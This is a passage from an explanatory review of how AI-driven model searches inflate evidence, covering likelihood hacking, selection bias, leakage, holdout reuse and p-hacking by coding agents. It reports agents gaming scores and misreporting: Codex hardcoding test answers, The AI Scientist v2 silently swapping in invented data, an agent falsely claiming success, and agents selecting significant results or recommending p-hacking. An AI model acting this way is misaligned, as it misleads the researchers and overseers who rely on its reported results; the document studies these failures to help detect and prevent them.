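DisCo had a more basic problem, because BIC rewarded invalid programs. In one of its tasks, people made two choices in each of 200 rounds, and the language model wrote programs to predict those choices. Some programs added a bonus to the option a person had chosen before calculating the probability of choosing it. With a large bonus, either option would get a probability near 1 whenever the person chose it, so the two probabilities would add up to nearly 2 instead of 1. This fits Karwowski and colleagues'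 definition of likelihood hacking. Over 100 choices, the bonus could improve BIC by up to 139 points compared with guessing, while adding a penalty of about 5.

DisCo normally runs a validator that alters the recorded choices and rejects programs whose predictions change when they should not. DisCo also removes redundant parameters. With both safeguards, five searches that started from a simple learning model had an average BIC of 221. Without them, the average was 158, and one search reached 37, which would require a typical predicted probability above 90% for the choices people actually made. Kwon and colleagues suspect that rule violations produced some of these low scores. Searches that started from a more elaborate model, however, scored about the same with both safeguards as with neither.

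Kwon and colleagues also tested GeCCo, an earlier system in which the language model writes the likelihood calculation itself. In each of three tasks, two of its five final models were invalid. Some used the choices they were meant to predict, and others miscalculated the likelihood. DisCo uses fixed scoring code, which rules out the likelihood error, and all of its final models passed the checks.

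BIC can mislead even when GeCCo's models are valid. In a memory task, the models adjusted their predictions to each person's previous answers. When Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored the models on the same answers, GeCCo's models had an average BIC of 77, better than a standard psychological model's 84. When they fitted the models to the first half of each person's answers and scored them on the second half, GeCCo's models averaged 838, much worse than the standard model's 62.

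## Held-out scores after many attempts

Testing GeCCo's memory models on answers not used to fit them revealed a weakness that BIC had not revealed. A held-out test like this is most reliable the first time it is used. Discovery loops tend to score every candidate on the same held-out points and keep the best, and they often show the proposer the scores before it writes again. The winning score is then no longer an unbiased estimate of how well the winner will predict new data.

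### How much luck the winner has

Selection-induced bias comes from keeping the luckiest of many noisy scores, so it grows with the number of candidates.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, define the bias for leave-one-out scores as

bias = estimated elpd of the winner − true elpd of the winner

where elpd is the expected log score on a new dataset of the same size. If the scores of K equally good candidates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner's average lead is the expected maximum of K draws from that curve. McLatchie and Vehtari approximate it by

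σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with probability p below it. This version errs slightly on the high side. The table gives more exact averages, in nats, for errors with a standard deviation of 4 nats.

| Correlation between candidates' errors | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
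| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

If the errors are independent, the winner's score is inflated by about 6 nats with 10 candidates, 10 nats with 100 and 13 nats with 1,000. A difference of 10 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. BoxLM scores at most 24 programs in a search on real data. At this level of error, choosing the best of 24 would inflate the winner's score by 7 or 8 nats.

Candidates in a real search are rarely independent. They are scored on the same test points, and a proposer that revises earlier programs produces many near-copies. An outlier that every candidate predicts badly lowers all the scores and gives none of them an advantage. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which gives the lower rows of the table.

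McLatchie and Vehtari estimate σ from the scores. They subtract a baseline model's score from each candidate's and fit half a bell curve to the upper half of the differences. An error that all candidates share does not affect the spread of these differences, so the estimate partly allows for correlation. They still list correlated predictions as a limitation, and in simulations where strong priors made the models more alike, the method slightly underestimated the bias.

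If the best candidate leads the baseline by less than the expected maximum, McLatchie and Vehtari treat all the candidates as equivalent. In forward search, which adds one predictor at a time, they also subtract 1.5 times the expected maximum from each gain smaller than that maximum. The factor exceeds 1 because a dataset that inflates a model's leave-one-out score can also make the fitted model worse. They take the size of this effect from a single published example, so they call their choice heuristic and repeat some experiments with factors of 1 and 2. A separate test set would not need the extra 0.5, because its errors don't affect the fit.

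The bias is negligible when it is small compared with the standard error of the winner's score. This is usually true with two candidates, where standard errors of 4 nats give a bias of about 2.3 nats. It is also true when one candidate is far better than the rest, because chance then rarely affects which candidate wins.

In one simulation, McLatchie and Vehtari compared up to 100 regressions, only one of which used a real predictor, on 100 observations. With 100 candidates, selection appreciably inflated the chosen model's score unless the real predictor's correlation with the outcome exceeded about 0.3, close to the 0.34 that extended BIC required in the example with 50 noise predictors. Yet the chosen model predicted new data almost as well as the best one available. The inflation is therefore a problem for a scientist who reports the score as support for a theory, but not for a user who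 only wants a forecast.

The calculation assumes that extreme errors are rare. McLatchie and Vehtari check this by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to the highest scores, which requires at least ten candidates. If the fit suggests infinite variance, they recommend slower methods such as nested cross-validation.

### Adapting to earlier scores

Picking the candidate with the highest held-out score inflates the evidence for it, even if all the candidates were written in advance. The inflation can be much larger when a loop writes new candidates in response to earlier scores.

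If 1,000 yes-or-no test labels are coin tosses, no rule can have a true accuracy above 50%, but the best of 100 random rules will score about 54% on them. If every rule that scored below 50% is reversed and all 100 then vote on each label, the combined rule scores about 60%. Each rule has a tiny lucky advantage on these particular labels, and the vote adds the advantages together. With 1,000 random rules, the best one scores about 55% and the vote about 79%.

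This is ordinary model-building, in which an analyst combines what seemed to help. Nobody has to see a label or intend to cheat. The formula for the maximum of 1,000 draws would correct the 55% but not the 79%, because nobody could have listed the combined rule as a candidate beforehand. A proposer that reads its earlier programs' scores can recover information about the test points in the same way, as in the earlier reconstruction of 20 coin tosses from 20 scores.

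### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model by some route other than the reported scores. This can happen during fitting, for example when a program picks the best of 50 noise predictors using all the rows and only then splits the data. The test rows have then helped to choose the predictor, so the held-out score will make noise look useful.

Test data can also leak through pretraining, which is why Domke invented new test problems. BoxLM's dataset of 27 dugongs is a standard teaching example, and splitting it into training and test sets would not remove it from a language model's memory.

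An agent may also be able to read the scored data. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two coding agents to write software that finds Quran verses in 258 transcribed recordings. The agents could see the answers used to score the software. In each of its three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse identifiers into its code, and it reached an average error of 0.007. Anthropic's Claude Code did not write any verse identifiers into its code and reached an average error of 0.078.

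In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, removed the expected answers from error reports, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, along with Codex's large lead. On the held-out recordings, Codex's error was 0.085, excluding mistakes on recordings that contained no recitation, and Claude Code's was 0.121. Because they made all four changes at once, the study cannot show how much the held-out set contributed, but it does show that the original error of 0.007 was poor evidence of performance.

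An evaluator can estimate how much chance inflates the best of many held-out scores, and can limit how much repeated scoring reveals about the held-out data. Leakage has no comparable correction, because its effect depends on what leaked and how the proposer used it.

### What research agents' scores show

The benchmark *MLE-bench* (2024) turns 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, into tasks for AI agents. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search for solutions to these tasks. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) later reported that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Even a perfect validation method could not recover all of that gap, because the best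 test score among many submissions is partly due to luck.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for the cause. In one version of their system, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, as in earlier work. In the other, the researchers fixed the splits in advance, hid the labels and computed every score outside the agent. They also kept a second hidden set for the final choice. The table gives the average position on the contest leaderboards, where 100 is the top.

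| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden, external evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the winner on the second hidden set made little difference compared with choosing it on the set that had guided the search for three days. If the search had been overfitting the first set, using a fresh one should have helped. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and faulty scoring code, rather than to memorised data. One bug gave perfect validation scores whatever the split. A search that keeps the highest score will select a solution that triggers such a bug, and no formula based on normally distributed noise would predict an error that large. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing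 power.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reached a similar result on eight machine-learning tasks. Their agents, versions of Claude Opus, made up to several hundred attempts per run and received only a validation score for each model. Validation and holdout performance stayed close throughout. The researchers then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Some of these tasks used smaller validation sets or deliberately mislabelled data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

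Bertran and colleagues also devised a test for this kind of overfitting. They summarised each winning strategy in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary and the training data to a fresh agent. A summary that short should have room for a sound strategy but not for details of particular validation examples. The fresh agent failed to match the score in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64. A discovery system could test a statistical model the same way, provided the summary left out any constants tuned to the test data.

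Some systems use test results to decide what to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers. They gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst by training and validation results. In half the trials they reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best test result.

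| Candidate selected | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

A selection step that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions. The experiment does not measure how much the practice raises published scores. The size of that increase depends on how similar the real candidates are.

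To look for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that expected accuracy without leakage was at most 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. The logs showed no use of test data in training. The system had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or invented one, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. An automated auditor that read only the papers detected such problems with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When it also read the logs and code, its accuracy was 74%, but it still flagged 30% of the projects that had no problem.

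People who evaluate agents can introduce the same bias. *FML-bench* (2025) runs each agent three times and reports the run with the best test result. If the runs differ only by chance, this adds about 0.85 standard deviations to the score. An agent's own report can be even less reliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the results passed verification.

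### A sealed test and nested cross-validation

The simplest defence is a test set that nobody uses until the search is over. The evaluator sets the data aside before the proposer sees anything, lets the search choose one model using the remaining data, and then scores that model once. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. With n test points, the measured score lies within

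√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 points and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. Scoring ten finalists, all fixed before anyone opens the test set, widens it only to 5.5 points.

Data held out for testing can't be used to improve the model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues withheld 20% of their labelled data from the search and the final choice. The guarantee also applies only once, because if the proposer resumes work after a disappointing result, its next model depends on the test set.

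Nested cross-validation uses every data point for both searching and scoring, but it requires repeating the search. The evaluator divides the data into, say, ten parts and hides one. A complete search runs on the other nine, including any inner cross-validation needed to choose a winner, and the evaluator scores that winner on the hidden part. The evaluator repeats this until each part has been hidden once, then averages the ten scores. The average is a nearly unbiased estimate of how well the search procedure performs with slightly less data than the full set. It does not establish how well any one model performs, since the ten searches may choose ten different models.

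McLatchie and Vehtari consider this too computationally demanding for many statistical searches, some of which take hours to run once. Their own correction needs only the scores the search has already produced. Before the second search, an evaluator can replace an AI proposer with a fresh agent that has an empty context, whereas a human analyst cannot forget the full dataset. The evaluator must also isolate the new agent's files, because some of the agents Askarbekuly and colleagues tested read work from parallel runs or left notes for later ones. The new agent still retains anything learned in pretraining.

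### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

If the proposer needs feedback during the search, the evaluator can limit how much each answer reveals. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed such a method for contest leaderboards. It uses a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and keeps a record of the best loss so far.
2. When a new model arrives, the evaluator computes its loss on the hidden data.
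3. If the loss beats the record by more than one step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest step, makes it the new record and reports it.
4. Otherwise, the evaluator reports the old record again.

Suppose the record is 0.30. A model with a loss of 0.295 gets the answer 0.30, and one with a loss of 0.284 gets 0.28. In the example with 1,000 random labels, a step of 0.05 would give nearly all the random rules the same answer. The analyst could not tell which rules to reverse, so the vote would gain almost nothing.

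The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. A loss between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, so there are few sequences and few models that the feedback could lead to. Blum and Hardt then apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once. For k submissions and n test points, the gap between the reported record and the true loss of the best submission is at most of order

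(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

No method can reduce the error below order √(log k / n). But with full scores, the error can grow as √k, as in the voting example.

The guarantee is loose in practice. For 10,000 test points, 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.05, Blum and Hardt's theorem bounds the error at about 16 percentage points with 95% confidence. Bertran and colleagues get a tighter bound by reporting only whether a model beat the record and by fixing the budget in advance at 50 submissions and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation points, their bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. On all eight tasks, agents given only these one-bit answers matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of agents that saw full scores.

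The method hides small real improvements, which may be the only ones left late in a search. It is also weaker when each agent has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so many parallel agents should share one record. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets participants severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the test set is small.

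Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, allow a wider range of questions. Their Thresholdout algorithm gives the analyst full access to a training set. The analyst submits a function, such as a model's loss on each data point, and the algorithm compares the function's averages on the training set and the holdout. If the averages differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Otherwise, it only confirms the training result.

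The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single data point can influence an answer. It lets the number of questions grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. Once that limit is reached, the evaluator needs new data.

Both guarantees require scores within a fixed range. Log scores have no such range, because a density can be arbitrarily high and a point the model predicts badly can lower the score by any number of nats. An evaluator could cap the loss on each point, but the capped score would no longer be the quantity statisticians want to maximise.

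Another algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, avoids this restriction by answering only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's held-out score exceeds a set value. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 1,024 different models. If any one model fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, the chance that the final model does so is at most about 0.1%. After 20 answers, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. None of these methods detects an unnormalised program, whose bonus can persist on fresh data.

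### Kaggle, ImageNet and small datasets

Large public benchmarks show less overfitting from repeated use than the theory might suggest. In one of two 2019 studies reviewed by Bertran and colleagues, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In the other, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that scored higher on the old test sets mostly scored higher on the new ones too, so the fall probably came from differences between the image sets rather than adaptation to the old ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

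This is plausibly because competing models make similar predictions, which reduces the effective number of attempts, and because contestants mostly combine familiar methods rather than search for quirks of the test set. Bertran and colleagues' experiments support the second explanation for AI agents, since prompts of 32 tokens were enough to reproduce 38 of 41 improvements. Automation alone does not make adaptive overfitting severe, and for most of the agents tested in *MLS-Bench* (2026), repeated refinement narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data.

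The size of the test set matters more. On ImageNet's usual evaluation set of 50,000 images, a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 equally good independent models would look only 0.6 points better than it is. With 100 test examples, it would look 14 points better. Real candidates are correlated, so both figures are too high, but the ratio between them remains.

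Some AI benchmarks are already this small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Scientific datasets are often even smaller, and the reassuring explanations fit them less well. A proposer that has the whole dataset in its prompt, as BoxLM's does, is more like Bertran and colleagues' agents with full access than a Kaggle contestant. The limited-feedback methods also help little with so few data points. With 100 validation points, Bertran and colleagues' bound at the seventh improvement would widen from 4.7 percentage points to 33. The evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet therefore applies to automated searches with large, hidden test sets, but not to searches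 with a few dozen measurements.

A sealed test is also weak here, because setting aside a fifth of the 27 dugongs would leave about five for the final score. BoxLM's program scored 0.88 nats better than the expert's over all 27, or about 0.03 nats per animal. If the difference between the two programs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across animals, a lead of that size would need about 340 new dugongs to reach two standard errors.

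## How AI search compares with human p-hacking and the garden of forking paths

Statisticians studied the effects of searching for a good result long before AI systems wrote models, mostly among human researchers who report p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives at least 14 heads or at least 14 tails about 11.5% of the time, so 14 heads has a p-value of about 0.115. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect and the researcher chose the test in advance, about 5% of datasets give a significant result.

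### P-hacking

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 participants per group, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom in the analysis could report a significant effect.

| Freedom in the analysis | Chance of a false positive |
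|---|---|
| Two related outcomes: test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or none | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four freedoms acted independently, they would produce a false positive about 36% of the time. The actual rate is much higher because the researcher can combine them, testing each outcome with each set of controls on each pair of conditions. Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which selective reporting made it appear that hearing the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students about a year and a half younger.

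### The garden of forking paths

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the same inflation can occur when a researcher runs a single test and has no wish to cheat, if different data would have led to a different test. In one of their examples, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it concerns healthcare or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher tests men and finds a theory that explains why. Had it appeared only among women, the researcher could have tested women instead and found a theory to explain that result.

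Suppose a researcher plots the results for equal numbers of men and women, then tests only the group with the larger difference. If there is no real effect, the test will be significant in 9.75% of datasets, the same rate as if the researcher had run both tests and reported the better one.

Many AI proposers, including BoxLM's, are in this position, because they read the data before they write their first program.

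### Bayesian scores and selection

Discovery systems often use marginal likelihoods instead of p-values, and Bayesians have long argued that their conclusions should not depend on what other tests someone might have run. This argument has merit when the models and priors are fixed in advance. A researcher who checks the p-value after every new observation will eventually get one below 0.05, even with no effect. By contrast, if the null model is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20, at any sample size, is at most 1 in 20.

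Choosing among models, however, can produce misleading evidence. In the earlier example with 25 measurements, one model set the mean to zero and the other gave it a bell-curve prior, here with a standard deviation of 1. When the mean is zero, the Bayes factor in favour of an unknown mean reaches 3 in about 1.7% of datasets. If a search calculates this Bayes factor for 50 unrelated outcomes, all with a mean of zero, and reports only the largest, the reported value reaches 3 about 58% of the time and 10 about 19% of the time.

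Dividing a fixed prior probability among the alternatives would correct for this, as it did for the programs that copied the coin tosses. Reporting only the winner's Bayes factor, without this correction, inflates the evidence much as p-hacking does.

An AI search can also try different priors. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes asking Claude Code to reproduce a published study and vary its key analytic decisions. With very little guidance, the agent proposed changing the prior as well as the terms in the model. Unlike a sensitivity analysis, picking the prior with the best score and reporting only that result is p-hacking with a score other than the p-value.

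### Agents with opposing beliefs

AI agents reach different results from the same data even when nobody steers them. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund. The agents often measured the same thing differently, for example by counting trading volume in shares or in dollars. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that AI analysts reproduce much of the variety seen among human research teams, at far lower cost.

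In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief influences these choices. They used four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received one stating the opposing belief. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fitted 100 models in ten rounds of ten. It had access to its earlier results throughout, then chose one model to report.

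On immigration, the agents' reports tended to match their assigned beliefs. The average estimates of the two groups differed by 0.020. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey data and stated their own views on immigration, the gap was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The agents' estimates also differed in the expected direction on the other three questions.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained, so analysis choices alone can produce opposing conclusions even when no link exists.

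The agents' logs of every model show where the bias entered. In the first round, the two groups' estimates were nearly the same. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as the agents explored different kinds of model, and grew again when each agent chose a model to report. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country usually gave negative estimates, whereas models that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used new arrivals more often.

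In one case, two agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and set out to adjust for them. A reviewer could reasonably accept either decision.

Reviewers accepted most of the reports. A separate AI reviewer, running GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the results above include only those. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field rated each report in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed, so the 78% is approximate. All the reviewers saw a summary of the one reported model but not the other 99 models, so they could not detect selection.

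The experiment required every agent to fit 100 models, so it does not show how many an agent would fit if given the choice. The effect also seems to depend on the language model. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one, close to the original result. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in line with its assigned belief.

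### Significant findings where there are no effects

The newer models still select results when prompted for something striking. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers encouraged the agent to explore the data and asked it for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study.

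| Agent | Runs that reported p ≤ 0.05 | Independent tests needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

A single test chosen in advance would have been significant in about 5% of runs. The last column shows how many independent tests an analyst would have to run, reporting only the best, to match each agent's rate. Tests on the same dataset overlap, so these numbers are only a guide. If the 18 measured outcomes were independent, picking the best would give a significant result in about 60% of runs, which suggests that three of the four agents also used other choices, such as subgroups and control variables.

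The analyses themselves were sound. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for a version of the trial with a real effect and ran them on new datasets with no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should. The false positives came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

GPT-6-Luna behaved much the same way with real data. The researchers took data from three published economics studies and shuffled the treatment, or invented one, so that it could not affect the outcome. The agent reported a significant result on 99 of 102 datasets.

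The harm this does depends on how the reader uses the finding. The agents were instructed to find a lead for further research and to discuss the finding's exploratory nature, so a team that tests the lead on new data loses little. The danger is that someone takes the p-value at face value, and the reports did not do enough to prevent that. Three of the four agents adjusted nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, correcting for a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. But no agent ever returned the adjusted p-value as its finding, and the opening of the report included the adjusted value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

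### Instructions to find support, and refusals

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that agents' estimates were much harder to shift. They gave Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) the immigration question under three prompts, running each agent 20 times per prompt. The first prompt was neutral, the second added an anti-immigration belief, and the third told the agent to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

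The stated belief had no clear effect on the estimates or the conclusions. The instruction to select barely changed the estimates but greatly changed Claude Code's conclusions.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly below zero | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
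| Codex, told to select | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code rarely relaxed a standard it had set for itself, but it often set none. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of 20 plans contained a rule for what would count as support, compared with 8 of 20 under the instruction to select. Among the runs without a rule, at least 10 of the 12 instructed runs concluded in favour, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs.

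The stable estimates are less reassuring than they first appear, because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every model an agent ran. An agent that ran the usual models and then emphasised the favourable ones would show no change. Miao and colleagues measured only the model that each agent chose to report. The two studies disagree about whether a stated belief has an effect, but they used different language models, and the later rerun suggests that this matters. They also gave the agents different tasks, and only Miao's agents had to fit 100 models and pick one.

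In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues found that the agents refused some explicit requests to p-hack, and that ordinary or leading wording shifted their estimates only modestly. However, some prompts got past the refusals.

An agent also refuses only if it treats the request as p-hacking, which may depend on the task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. On the full data, the agent declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 results, explaining that this would overstate the evidence. In repeated runs, its choice of analysis did not depend on whether the result was significant. Yet the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the datasets with no effects.

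### P-hacking in practice

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned users. Fixed code produces every number, and the language model only decides which procedures to run. This guards against invented figures but still lets the model choose the analysis. Daley and colleagues report that in "a number of sessions", for which they give no rate, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. They compare this behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user wants, and now audit completed sessions for signs of it.

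Evidence from published research is less direct. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for papers that used NHANES, a US national health survey, to link a single factor to a health condition. NHANES data are public, and free software can extract them automatically. The search found about 4 such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

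Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant association, but only 13 stayed significant after a correction for 28 tests. This can happen without any team p-hacking. If 28 teams test one factor each, they produce as many false positives as one team that tests 28, but none has an obvious reason to correct for the others' tests. There were also signs of selection within papers. Of the 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 10 used only some of the available survey years.

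A follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other paper. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled.

Suchak and colleagues infer the role of AI from the speed and similarity of the papers, but did not measure it. The number of papers jumped from about 4 a year to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November, so something else probably started the rise. Possible causes include convenient software for extracting the data and paper mills, which sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts.

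### Humans and AI systems compared

AI search differs most clearly from human search in cost. In an experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent fitted 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68. A single run may try few more models than a human team. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code averaged 53 models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of human teams. But a user can repeat runs until the budget runs out, and 10,000 models would cost $168 at the price in Miao's experiment. If there is no effect and the tests are independent, the smallest of 10,000 p-values is typically about 0.00007. Stricter significance thresholds therefore offer much less protection than they did when each analysis took someone hours.

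Intent matters little, whether a human or an AI runs the search. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to produce a compelling finding on immigration and welfare for a pro-immigration think tank. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes, described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", and chose the outcome with the clearest estimate. That estimate was negative, so the agent had followed the statistics rather than the client's politics. The researchers reran the agent on subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 16% of reruns where the p-value was at least as low as the original, but in only 6% of the others. An agent's claim that results did not drive its decisions is therefore weak evidence, as a human researcher's would be.

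A researcher who p-hacks may gain a publication but risks their reputation. An AI agent has no career, so its habits come from its training and its prompt. Training that rewards answers users like could plausibly teach an agent to supply significant results, and training on a model's score, as in Karwowski and colleagues' experiment, directly rewards inflation. None of the experiments on coding agents described here varied the training, so we can only guess at its role in p-hacking. Everyone who uses the same AI model gets an agent with similar habits, and a new release can change those habits, as happened with the effect of stated beliefs.

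AI systems can also use exploits that a human modeller would not. P-hackers usually choose among tests that are valid on their own, partly because the result has to satisfy reviewers. A proposer trained only to raise a score does not have that constraint, and may resort to likelihood hacking. One of the models that Karwowski and colleagues trained submitted a regression whose score improves as its predictions get worse. People can inflate a likelihood by accident, but it is hard to imagine a person submitting such a regression.

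In other ways, an AI search is easier to examine. Human researchers rarely record the analyses they discard, whereas software can log everything an agent runs. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines such logs with a final evaluation on held-out data. But logs cannot show which analyses the agent would have run on different data, and some providers release only summaries of a model's reasoning. A user can also start 20 agents, keep the log with the best result and delete the rest.

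The greatest advantage of AI search over human analysis is that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again, which is impossible with a human team that has already seen the data. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an agent on subsamples to estimate its selection multiplier, which measures how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when the p-value looks favourable than it is overall. Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and run agents with different beliefs to estimate an m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

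## Estimating and correcting for an agent's search

How far an agent's reported p-value overstates the evidence depends on how strongly the agent favours analyses with low p-values. A researcher can measure this tendency, which the agent's report does not show, by rerunning the agent on subsamples of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues call this method selective replay.

### Selective replay

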